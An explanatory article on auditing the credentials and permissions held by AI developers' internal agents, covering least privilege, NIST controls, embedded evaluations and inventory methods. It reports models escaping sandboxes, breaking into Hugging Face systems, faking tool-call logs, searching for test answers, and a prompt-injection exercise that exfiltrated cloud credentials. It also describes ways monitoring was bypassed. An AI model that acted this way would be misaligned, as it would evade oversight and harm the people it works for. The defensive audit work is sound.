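# Auditing the tokens and permissions that AI developers grant to their internal systems

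## What tokens and permissions are, and what an audit of them asks

An access audit compares what a computer system can reach with what it needs for its work. At a company that develops AI, the audited systems include internal agents, which are AI models that the company runs for its own work and that use tools to do things such as write code, run experiments or respond when a service fails. An agent can do this work only if other systems accept its requests, including the repository that stores the code, the cluster that runs the experiments and the service that keeps the logs. The access controls that accept or refuse these requests are much older than AI agents, and most of what an auditor checks is a setting in them.

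### How a system gets access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that researchers on AI agents still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for an entity that can receive authorisations, and they call it the unit of accountability. They also distinguish authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants that principal access to something. For example, a repository's server may authenticate an agent without authorising it to delete a branch.

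A system proves that it may act by presenting a credential, such as a password, an API key or a token. A token is a credential that an authority has issued for a stated scope and usually for a limited time. The scope is a set of permissions, each of which is the right to perform one action on one resource or class of resources, such as reading a particular repository or restarting a particular service.

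*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes a standard way of issuing tokens on the web. Before OAuth, people who wanted an outside application to use their data often had to give it their password. The application could then access everything the password protected, and the owner could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application using it. Under OAuth, the owner approves a request and an authorisation server issues a token. The application presents the token to the server that holds the data, which checks it. An auditor therefore has two servers to check, because the authorisation server sets what the token permits and the server holding the data has to enforce that limit.

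### One request from a coding agent

Suppose an internal agent has to find out why a test fails in one repository and propose a fix. The code is on GitHub, a hosting service for software projects, and an engineer creates a token for the job. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes how to choose which repositories the token covers, which permissions it carries (each set to read, write or, in a few cases, admin), and when it expires. The engineer limits the token to the one repository, gives it write access to the contents, and sets it to expire after thirty days.

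The agent sends its request with the token attached. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on using such tokens, specifies how a server should respond. If the token has expired or been revoked, the server returns error 401. If the token is valid but its scope doesn't cover the request, the server returns error 403. Otherwise, the server carries out the request.

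This exchange does not include the reason for the request. The server has no record of the failing test, and it cannot tell a sensible change from a disastrous one if the same permission covers both. It also does not verify that the sender is the agent for which the engineer made the token. Jones and Hardt call this a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it in any way that any other holder can. They discourage putting tokens in web addresses because servers routinely log addresses, and a token copied from a log works as well as the original.

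If the token is made read-only, the agent can still diagnose the failure, but it cannot push a fix, so a person has to apply it. The only direct harm the agent can still do is disclose what it reads. That can be serious if a developer has left a password in the code, because the password may give access to something that the token does not. An auditor therefore has to check not just the token's stated scope but the agent's effective access, meaning everything it can reach in practice.

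If the token covers every repository, the agent can repair its one test exactly as before, so nobody notices that it can also access the rest of the company's code. Access that the agent's assigned tasks do not need is called excess access. GitHub's older "classic" tokens are designed to reach every repository that their owner can reach, across all of the owner's organisations.

A server keeps accepting a token that never expires, even years after the task has ended, unless somebody revokes it. GitHub removes tokens that have gone unused for a year, but a token that a forgotten script uses every night stays valid. Access that is valid whether or not a task is under way is called standing access. By contrast, the company issues a task-scoped credential for one task and withdraws it when the task ends.

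An access token's expiry can also understate how long an application keeps its access. Hardt's standard allows a second credential, the refresh token, which the application uses to obtain new access tokens as the old ones expire. Jones and Hardt give a sample response that contains a refresh token and an access token lasting 3,600 seconds. An auditor who recorded "one hour" would be wrong, because the application can keep renewing its access for as long as the refresh token works.

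### Whose rights the agent uses

A system can get access through an API key, an OAuth token or a cloud role. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with every call to a service. Many keys have no expiry date, and some give access to the whole account. An OAuth token is issued through the process above, with a set scope and lifetime. A cloud role is a named bundle of permissions on a cloud platform. A system that assumes the role receives temporary credentials for the session, so the auditor has to read both the role's permissions and the list of systems and people allowed to assume it.

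A service account is an identity, not a credential, and it belongs to a system instead of a person. An agent with its own service account appears under its own name in the logs, and an administrator can cut its permissions without affecting anyone else's. Under delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a person, using that person's rights. Hardt's standard provides for both.

An agent with delegated access can do no more than the person who delegated it, though that person often has extensive rights. On GitHub, a personal token can never exceed its owner's rights, so two people's tokens with identical settings can give quite different access. The scope for administering an organisation, for example, gives a great deal of administrative access in an organisation owner's token but none in an ordinary member's. Anyone auditing an agent with delegated access therefore has to examine the person's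 rights as well as the token.

### Least privilege

Auditors judge all these settings against a principle that also comes from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also gave a reason that applies directly to audits. When fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to examine if somebody suspects it has been misused.

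The permissions of GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, are an example of a narrow grant. GitHub says the agent can access private code only in the repository where it is working, can push to only one branch, and receives only secrets that somebody has added to its own environment. According to GitHub, the agent also cannot approve or merge its own work, and the person who asked for a change cannot approve it either.

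A "job", however, can mean a role or a single task. For human staff, companies usually take it to mean a role, because nobody could rewrite an engineer's permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that many companies do the same for agents. The agent receives a fixed set of credentials for anything the role might need, and all of them are exposed whether or not the current task uses them. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and issue only the permissions that task needs.

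Noyan tried this on tasks from an invented company. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure that would come from granting every permission. Adding a classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the figure to 84.4%. However, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in about a fifth of the test tasks, and the 84.4% includes the exposure removed by those mistaken refusals.

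*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about add-on packages that extend what agents can do. A package that sends its report to an outside address behaves properly if the user asked for that, but exceeds its privileges if the user wanted only a local summary. An auditor therefore needs to know the task to judge whether a permission is excessive.

### Why breadth matters at an AI developer

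In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that twelve months earlier the company would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude, its AI model, enough access to take down an internal service. According to the post, that level of access is now routine, and Anthropic's developers are more productive for it.

Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the blast radius keeps growing as models become more capable and receive more access. Anthropic accepts this because holding capable agents back has growing downsides too, and it treats capping the blast radius as the remaining engineering problem. This seems a fair approach, but it makes safety depend mostly on the cap. A statement that such access is routine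 doesn't show how many agents have it, to which services, or for how long.

Coding agents are the most obvious systems with broad access, but a developer may also run build systems that fetch code and publish releases, schedulers that start training jobs, incident tools that restart services, and assistants that read internal messages. Anthropic mentions that some of its agents read Slack messages. Broad access is a particular concern at an AI company because its repositories may hold the code that trains the next model, the tests that inform its release, and the systems that monitor the agents. An agent with write access to all of these could alter the controls that people cite to defend its access.

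### Three ways that access does harm

Access can lead to harm through error, misaligned action by the model, or takeover by an attacker. Anthropic's list differs slightly because it groups careless and malicious users under "user misuse".

A disputed incident at Amazon illustrates error. In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division use to track their spending. According to TechTarget's summary of a Financial Times report, an anonymous source said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which it says could occur with any developer tool, and says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions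 than expected". Gizmodo, relying on the Financial Times report, says Kiro had delegated access with the engineer's own permissions, so it could push the change without the two approvals it normally needs.

Both accounts involve permissions that were too broad for safe use, so the dispute over blame matters less for an access audit. An auditor could have found the role before the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that serve live customers.

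Misaligned action means the model takes a harmful step nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to finish a task and searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company also observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to forbid. Narrow access has its clearest advantage over persuasion or monitoring here because, as Noyan points out, an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons.

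An attacker can take over an AI system without any fault in the model. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) concerns an AI coding assistant whose automated build system held what AWS calls an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token. A companion bulletin from AWS (2025) explains that an attacker submits a proposed code change, which extracts the token from memory when the build system runs it. Because the token allowed writing, the attacker could commit malicious code to the repository, and AWS released version 1.84.0 of the assistant with that code inside. The code did no damage, but only because a syntax error in the attacker's code kept it from running. A read-only token would have prevented the commit. The token belonged to a build system rather than an AI agent, so an audit that listed only agents' credentials would have missed it.

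An attacker can also steer an agent without stealing anything first. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with a hidden purpose. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from a legitimate user, defences that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by denying the agent access to the file or blocking the transfer at the network.

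### The audit's three questions

The auditor checks whether each system has more access than its work requires. This takes an account of what the system can reach and an equally concrete account of what it does. "Fixes failing tests in this repository" is specific enough to compare with the system's permissions, while "engineering support" is too vague. A developer may argue that broad access is acceptable where little can go wrong, and may sort its systems into risk tiers, each with its own access rules. The auditor then has to judge that argument as well as the permissions.

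An auditor checks whether anything enforces the limits on an agent's access. If the agent's instructions tell it to leave the main branch alone, it may still be able to change the branch, whereas a server that returns error 403 blocks the change. A written access policy also enforces nothing unless a setting implements it. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which can set a hard boundary on what it can reach.

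*Does the limit stay in force as systems change?* Credentials issued before a new rule can keep working after it. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains that if an organisation caps token lifetimes, GitHub blocks members' longer-lived tokens from that organisation but does not revoke them, so they may still give access to anything else they cover. Administrators can switch off some of the Copilot agent's default limits, including its firewall and the requirement for human approval before automated workflows run. Engineers also change teams, and agents get new tools. At Anthropic, a level of access went from out of the question to routine in twelve months, so an audit finding needs a date and a list of the changes that would reopen it.

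## Setting the criteria and getting access to the records

Before an audit starts, someone has to decide which systems and dates it covers, what standard the systems' access must meet, and which records and people the auditor can reach. A developer that makes these decisions alone can determine much of the result. For example, if it limits the audit to AI agents, it excludes build systems like the one behind the Amazon Q compromise.

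### Which systems, and which dates

Defining the systems to be audited by what they can do is safer than defining them by product name. A workable definition covers every non-human identity that can obtain a credential and every agent that acts with a person's rights. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR found the monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed subagents, which are agents started by other agents. An access audit that covered only "Claude Code" could easily have the same gaps. The auditor's report should list what the audit left out and who asked for each exclusion.

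A copy of the settings from one day shows only what the systems could reach on that day. It would not show, for example, that an agent received administrator rights for an incident in August and lost them in September. To cover a period, the auditor needs dated logs and change records, and the audit can go back only as far as those records do. Logs can also be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of container resets and early terminations. An auditor should therefore ask at the start how long the developer keeps each log and what the log omits.

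### The standard for judging access

The most obvious standard is the developer's own policy. It uses the company's names for systems and roles, and the developer can hardly dispute it. But the policy may be loose. If it gives agents whatever access an engineer has, an agent could write to every repository and still comply. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI requires isolation for workloads that run model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, while Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents. Each company could pass an audit against its own policy even if their agents had very different access.

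Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A claim such as "no internal agent can read the model weights" makes a good criterion because one counterexample refutes it. However, an auditor who tests only claims has no criterion for judging access that the developer has never mentioned.

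An outside standard avoids that problem. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that applies to federal systems and that many companies adopt voluntarily. Under control AC-6, on least privilege, organisations should allow users, and processes acting for users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. This covers an agent with delegated access. NIST's discussion of the control extends the principle to system processes in general, so it also covers an agent with its own service account.

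AC-6 has optional additions, which NIST calls enhancements. One requires the organisation to review privileges at a set interval and remove those it cannot justify. Another prevents listed software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, which is a useful rule for a coding agent. NIST leaves the interval and the list for the organisation to fill in, so the auditor has to ask for the completed version. An organisation that says it follows AC-6 could be reviewing privileges every month or every three years.

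A companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess each control by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. For AC-6, the assessor examines items such as the list of authorised access, the system configuration and the audit records, and interviews the people who decide what access each task needs. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The checklist is sound, but it does not specify whether an agent's "assigned task" is a single bug fix or its role for the whole year. Noyan's experiment suggests that this choice greatly affects how much access counts as excess.

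NIST has also started to address agents directly. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise their actions. The paper invites comments and sets no requirements, so an auditor can draw questions from it but cannot fail a developer for not following it.

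The auditor should probably judge the access twice, once against the developer's policy and once against AC-6. Suppose the policy lets incident agents restart any production service, and the agent under audit looks after three services out of four hundred. The agent complies with the policy but fails AC-6, so the developer needs to change both the policy and the agent's settings. The auditor should put the criteria in writing, including what counts as a task, before seeing any records, because afterwards the auditor and the developer will both know which reading of the criteria gives a clean result.

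### The records that GovAI proposes to examine

Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to assess, among other things, "agent affordances, permissions, and credentials", where affordances are the tools and websites an agent can use. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published their paper in September 2026.

Evaluators would check whether the developer has deliberately fitted all three to the agent's tasks and how it grants increases. They would also check whether the agent can obtain credentials, compute or data that its tasks do not require. This second check has to cover more than the access the agent was granted, because an agent that can create a token for itself has more access than its settings show. The paper lists five kinds of record to examine but describes each in only a phrase, so an auditor has to work out what each can prove.

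*Compute credential provisioning* is how a developer issues credentials for computing power. Its records show who can get compute, how much they can get, and whether an agent can get it without a person's approval. Charnock and colleagues single out compute because an agent that gained unauthorised access to it could keep running, or expand its activity, without anyone knowing. But the records cover only credentials that the developer issued through this process. If an agent starts a job with an engineer's existing cloud role, there may be no new credential to find. The auditor therefore also needs usage figures, and METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track those.

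*Internal system access records* include lists of what an identity may reach and logs of what it did reach. A log entry is evidence that an identity opened a resource at a certain time, though an agent with delegated access may appear under its user's name. Logs cannot prove that the agent was unable to open something else, because unused access leaves no trace in them. A log's reliability also depends on which system wrote it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. METR and Redwood Research found that such techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A log on the server that received the agent's requests is usually harder for the agent to alter.

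*Agent permission configurations* are the main evidence of excess access because they list permissions that an agent has never used. But each configuration covers only one system, so it cannot show whether a file the agent is allowed to read contains a password for another system. It also cannot show whether the server enforces the setting.

*Runtime policy rules* apply when an agent tries to act. Google describes policy engines that compare each proposed action with set rules, then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. The rules show which actions the developer thought to forbid and what happens to an action no rule covers. They do not prove that every action goes through the engine. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the machine where the agent runs, made the monitoring system stop treating traffic as Claude Code's. A policy engine that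 relied on a similar label could have a similar weakness. The rules also cannot show whether people review actions before confirming them.

*Permission change records* show who requested more access, who approved it, when, and on what grounds. They are the best evidence of whether somebody chose a broad permission or nobody noticed it. The auditor can check that they are complete by comparing configurations from two dates. If a permission changed without a matching record, somebody bypassed the process. Complete records can still contain poor reasons, and they are unlikely to cover access that should have ended but didn't.

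The auditor can't tell from any of these records what the agents need for their work. To find out, the auditor has to see the tasks that staff assign and talk to the engineers who use the agents, the owners of the services that the agents reach, and whoever approves permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining access to infrastructure, staff and documents, partly because staff know about undocumented practices. They also warn that staff may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, when evaluators are present. A demonstration can help with this, because an auditor who watches an engineer request a new permission for an agent can see which approvals the system requires.

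### Internal audit, document review and embedded assessment

The developer's own auditors can reach these records most easily. They can repeat the audit whenever permissions change, without anyone negotiating redactions. However, they work for the company they are judging, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to release. They may also overlook the same problems the company does. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed the one involving subagents in less than a day.

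In a document review, outsiders read what the developer has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Such a review can find unsupported claims about permissions, but not tokens that the document leaves out.

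For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR still depended on the companies for most information about their internal systems. In an access audit, a similar questionnaire could at least put each company's answers on record for a later audit to check.

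In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This argument applies especially to permissions, which a model's outside users cannot see.

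Being on site does not guarantee enough access, though. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. A sensible arrangement would have internal auditors build the full list of credentials and embedded evaluators check a sample they choose themselves.

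### What the current assessments cover

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet trialled an embedded assessment of agents' security controls and permissions. That still seems to be true in early December. More embedded work has begun since September, but the assessments whose subjects are public cover other topics.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six also received company equipment and workspace. This access might well be broad enough for an audit of permissions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

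A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

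Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project that comes closest to an audit of permissions. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether models try to subvert controls during internal use. They may well find models with excess access. But a model that has never misused a permission may still have permissions it does not need, so finding no subversion would not show that the models' access is properly limited.

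These arrangements also differ in how evaluators can widen their access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He seems right based on the published terms, at least about Transluce. Transluce will, however, report its requests and OpenAI's refusals. An access auditor should insist on the right to do the same, because a refusal to show one group of credentials limits every conclusion about effective access.

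### Redaction and publication

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed limiting redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

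METR's November report describes a broader right to redact, under which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

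In an audit of permissions, nearly all the evidence is non-public, including the names of systems and the scopes of tokens. If the developer redacted all of it, readers might learn that access was "mostly appropriate" without seeing a single permission. The auditor can guard against this by agreeing with the developer beforehand on facts that the developer may not redact. These could include how many systems the audit covered, how many the auditor examined, how many had excess access, and which requests the developer refused.

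OpenAI's terms with Transluce would raise other problems for an access audit. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An access audit with the same restriction might have to omit agents that run on unreleased models, which may be the company's most capable agents.

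Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. That rule would matter a lot in an access audit, because an engineer's explanation may be the only evidence of why an agent has a permission. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo is allowed to disclose that.

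Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This feature is worth copying in an access audit, because such a committee could read about a dangerous token that would be unsafe to describe in public and ask whether anyone had revoked it.

### The security objection

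Developers can reasonably object to opening these records, because a list of which agents hold which credentials, and which services accept them, would help an attacker choose a target. Giving an auditor an account also creates another account that somebody could steal. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access controls, sandbox configurations and rules on outgoing traffic are sensitive enough that developers are reluctant to show them to outsiders, even on site.

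The paper's proposed safeguards include company-managed devices, narrow permissions, supervision, activity logs, quick revocation and checks on any material that leaves the building. Other industries already work this way. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices and get read-only access to a bank's systems. In US patent cases, experts read source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. To stop evaluators from carrying knowledge to a competitor, the paper suggests a cooling-off period before they can work for one. It adds that evaluators under such rules could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move to a competitor immediately.

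The auditor needs each token's owner, scope, expiry date and last use, but not the secret string that makes it work. The developer can therefore withhold that string, the most dangerous part of the records, without weakening the audit. The auditor's own account should have an expiry date and appear in the list of credentials under review. These measures largely address the objection to letting an auditor read the records.

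Publication is harder to make safe, because a detailed finding could guide an attacker until the developer fixes the problem. That justifies a delay, or a public version that gives numbers without naming systems, but not removing the finding altogether. The safeguards can also go too far. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer can undermine evaluators' independence if it has excessive control over their access, notes or records. For example, if staff must approve every query, they can see what the auditor plans to examine and clean it up first.

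### What the law and public commitments require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. It has no rule on agents' permissions, and ordinary excess access falls far below that threshold. But a developer that puts permission rules in its framework must follow them.

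Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside check. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. These developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section of the law. The quoted provisions do not mention permissions, but the annual audit could cover them if the framework contained rules on agents' access and the auditor had to check that the developer followed the framework. The auditor would then be judging the access against the developer's own policy, which could be loose.

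Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must have qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. These evaluators can examine a model's behaviour without checking the developer's access settings.

The chapter's security measures address permissions more directly. They call for signatories to restrict access to unreleased models' parameters to the people and software that need it, and to guard against theft or sabotage by the models themselves. This is a form of least privilege, and it would cover an internal agent's access to those parameters but not its access to anything else it might reach, such as logs or ordinary repositories.

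The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company may be able to keep that pledge without showing anyone its agents' permissions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and none of them is about permissions.

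## Listing every credential and tracing what it can reach

With the records available, an auditor can start to work out what each system can reach. The developer may never have done this itself. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for governing the identities that machines use, most organisations have no complete inventory of their AI agents' identities and no clear owner for them. The auditor can build an inventory in five steps:

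1. List the systems and the identities they act under.
2. List the credentials that each system holds, can read, or can use through another program.
3. Turn roles and group memberships into individual permissions.
4. Add what the system can reach through other systems and agents.
5. Go through the activity logs and look for identities that are missing from the list.

The first four steps depend on settings and on what staff know. The logs record what systems did, so they can reveal an agent that everyone has forgotten.

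### Whose identity each system uses

The inventory needs to list identities as well as products, because the same agent can act under different identities in different places. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a spectrum of these identities. At one end is a service account that does a single job and has no person's identity behind it. At the other end is a human credential, such as the one an employee uses when running an agent on a laptop, and that employee answers for whatever the agent does. In the middle, an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching, and Clinton warns that this makes it unclear who is accountable.

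A service account with one job is the easiest identity to audit, but the auditor should check that it has only one. Clinton puts Claude Tag, an agent that whole teams share in Slack, in this category. By July 2026, an internal system of the same kind was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. Writing that much code is a single job only in a loose sense, and an auditor would want to know whether all the system's sessions share one account.

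When several agents share a service account, the auditor should enter the account in the inventory once for each agent that uses it. Suppose one agent reads test results and another restarts failed jobs, both under the same account. The first agent can then restart jobs too, nobody can tell from the logs which agent acted, and nobody can withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises developers to avoid this problem by making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys. It also recommends denying access to any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry.

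An agent that borrows a person's credentials adds nothing to the list of credentials. When an engineer starts a coding agent on a laptop, nobody issues a new credential, and the services the agent contacts record the engineer's name rather than the agent's. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) examined five security incidents involving agents' or developers' credentials and identified this lack of attribution as one of four recurring failures. The auditor can list each combination of person and agent, since the agent's access depends on the person's rights. If there are too many combinations to check, the auditor can group people by role and start with those who have the most rights.

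A developer can make delegated access easier to list. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it. The machine gets a narrower token for each session, and revoking that token does not affect the user's own access. As of May 2026, Anthropic had not decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggested the answer may be a mix of the two.

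*Who Governs the Machine?* recommends recording each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access grants, associated systems and next review date. The owner's name is worth checking early, because an account whose owner has left the company may have nobody looking after it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that such accounts survive because companies update employees' accounts as people join, move and leave, but create service accounts outside that process and never review them. An account created for a project can keep its access to a customer database long after the project ends.

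### Which credentials it holds, can read or can use

The developer can usually export a list of the tokens it has issued, but the list may be incomplete. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* explains that an organisation's owners can view and revoke only fine-grained tokens, the newer kind with selectable repositories and permissions. They cannot see the older classic tokens, which tend to grant broader access. Classic tokens can also reach the organisation's resources without anyone's approval unless the organisation has restricted them, according to GitHub's *Managing requests for personal access tokens in your organization*. The export could therefore omit the most dangerous tokens. The restriction setting is worth checking before the export, because blocking classic tokens closes this gap.

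Some tokens do not appear in any list. In 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed data through a storage token that was valid until 2051. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that people create such tokens on their own computers, so Microsoft's Azure cloud platform has no record of how many exist. Trend Micro's *Shared Access Signature Tokens Expire Within an Hour* warns that auditors cannot use Azure's console or command line to look up when the tokens expire.

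The auditor cannot list these tokens, but can instead list the account keys that can sign them and everyone who can read those keys. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* recommends tokens secured with credentials from the company's identity directory instead of the account key, which at least gives the auditor a named identity to trace.

An agent may also be able to read credentials that nobody gave it. In the Anthropic exercise where Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, the credentials were in a file on the employee's laptop. They belonged to the employee's cloud tools, so a list of credentials issued to agents would not have included them. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often agents leak credentials. For an inventory, though, one success is enough to show that the agent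 could read the file and send out its contents.

Ganesan writes that a coding agent may also find keys for logging in to servers, GitHub tokens, cloud profiles and tokens for publishing software packages in a developer's environment. In 2025 attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code ran AI tools already on the machines to help search for secrets.

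The auditor should search from inside the agent's own environment, using the same user account, since an administrator's search could find files the agent cannot open. Obvious places to look include home directories, environment variables, the repository's history and the configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A survey of public GitHub repositories found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which were valid. An AI developer's private files may well contain fewer secrets, but the survey is a good reason to check them.

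An agent can have access through credentials stored outside its sandbox. Clinton's rule is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credentials to each request that needs them. The agent can't leak these credentials because it never sees them, but it can still make any request the proxy allows. The auditor should therefore list the proxy's credentials under the agent and mark them as ones the agent can use but not read.

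### From roles and groups to permissions

Many credentials lead only to the name of a role or group, and the auditor has to find out what that name allows. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, present a method for AWS. They draw a graph of users, groups, roles and services, with a link wherever one of them passes its permissions to another. If P(x) is the set of permissions that x has, each round of the calculation replaces it with

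P′(x) = P(x) ∪ P(y₁) ∪ P(y₂) ∪ …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the entities that pass their permissions to x. The calculation repeats until a round adds nothing new. Each set then contains everything that the entity has under the current settings, including permissions inherited from its groups and roles.

But some permissions allow their holder to create new links. Hu and Khurshid's example comes from the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a cloud server whose role allowed it to take on a second role that could read the stored data. In the first calculation, the server can switch roles but can't read the data. The auditor finds that the server can reach the data only after adding the link that the switch would create and running the calculation again.

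Hu and Khurshid went through more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways of gaining permissions:

- An identity can ask the cloud platform to attach a new permission to it.
- It can use another service to make the change.
- It can join a group or take on a role that already has the permission.
- It can change code that runs under another identity.
- It can create or reset another identity's credentials.

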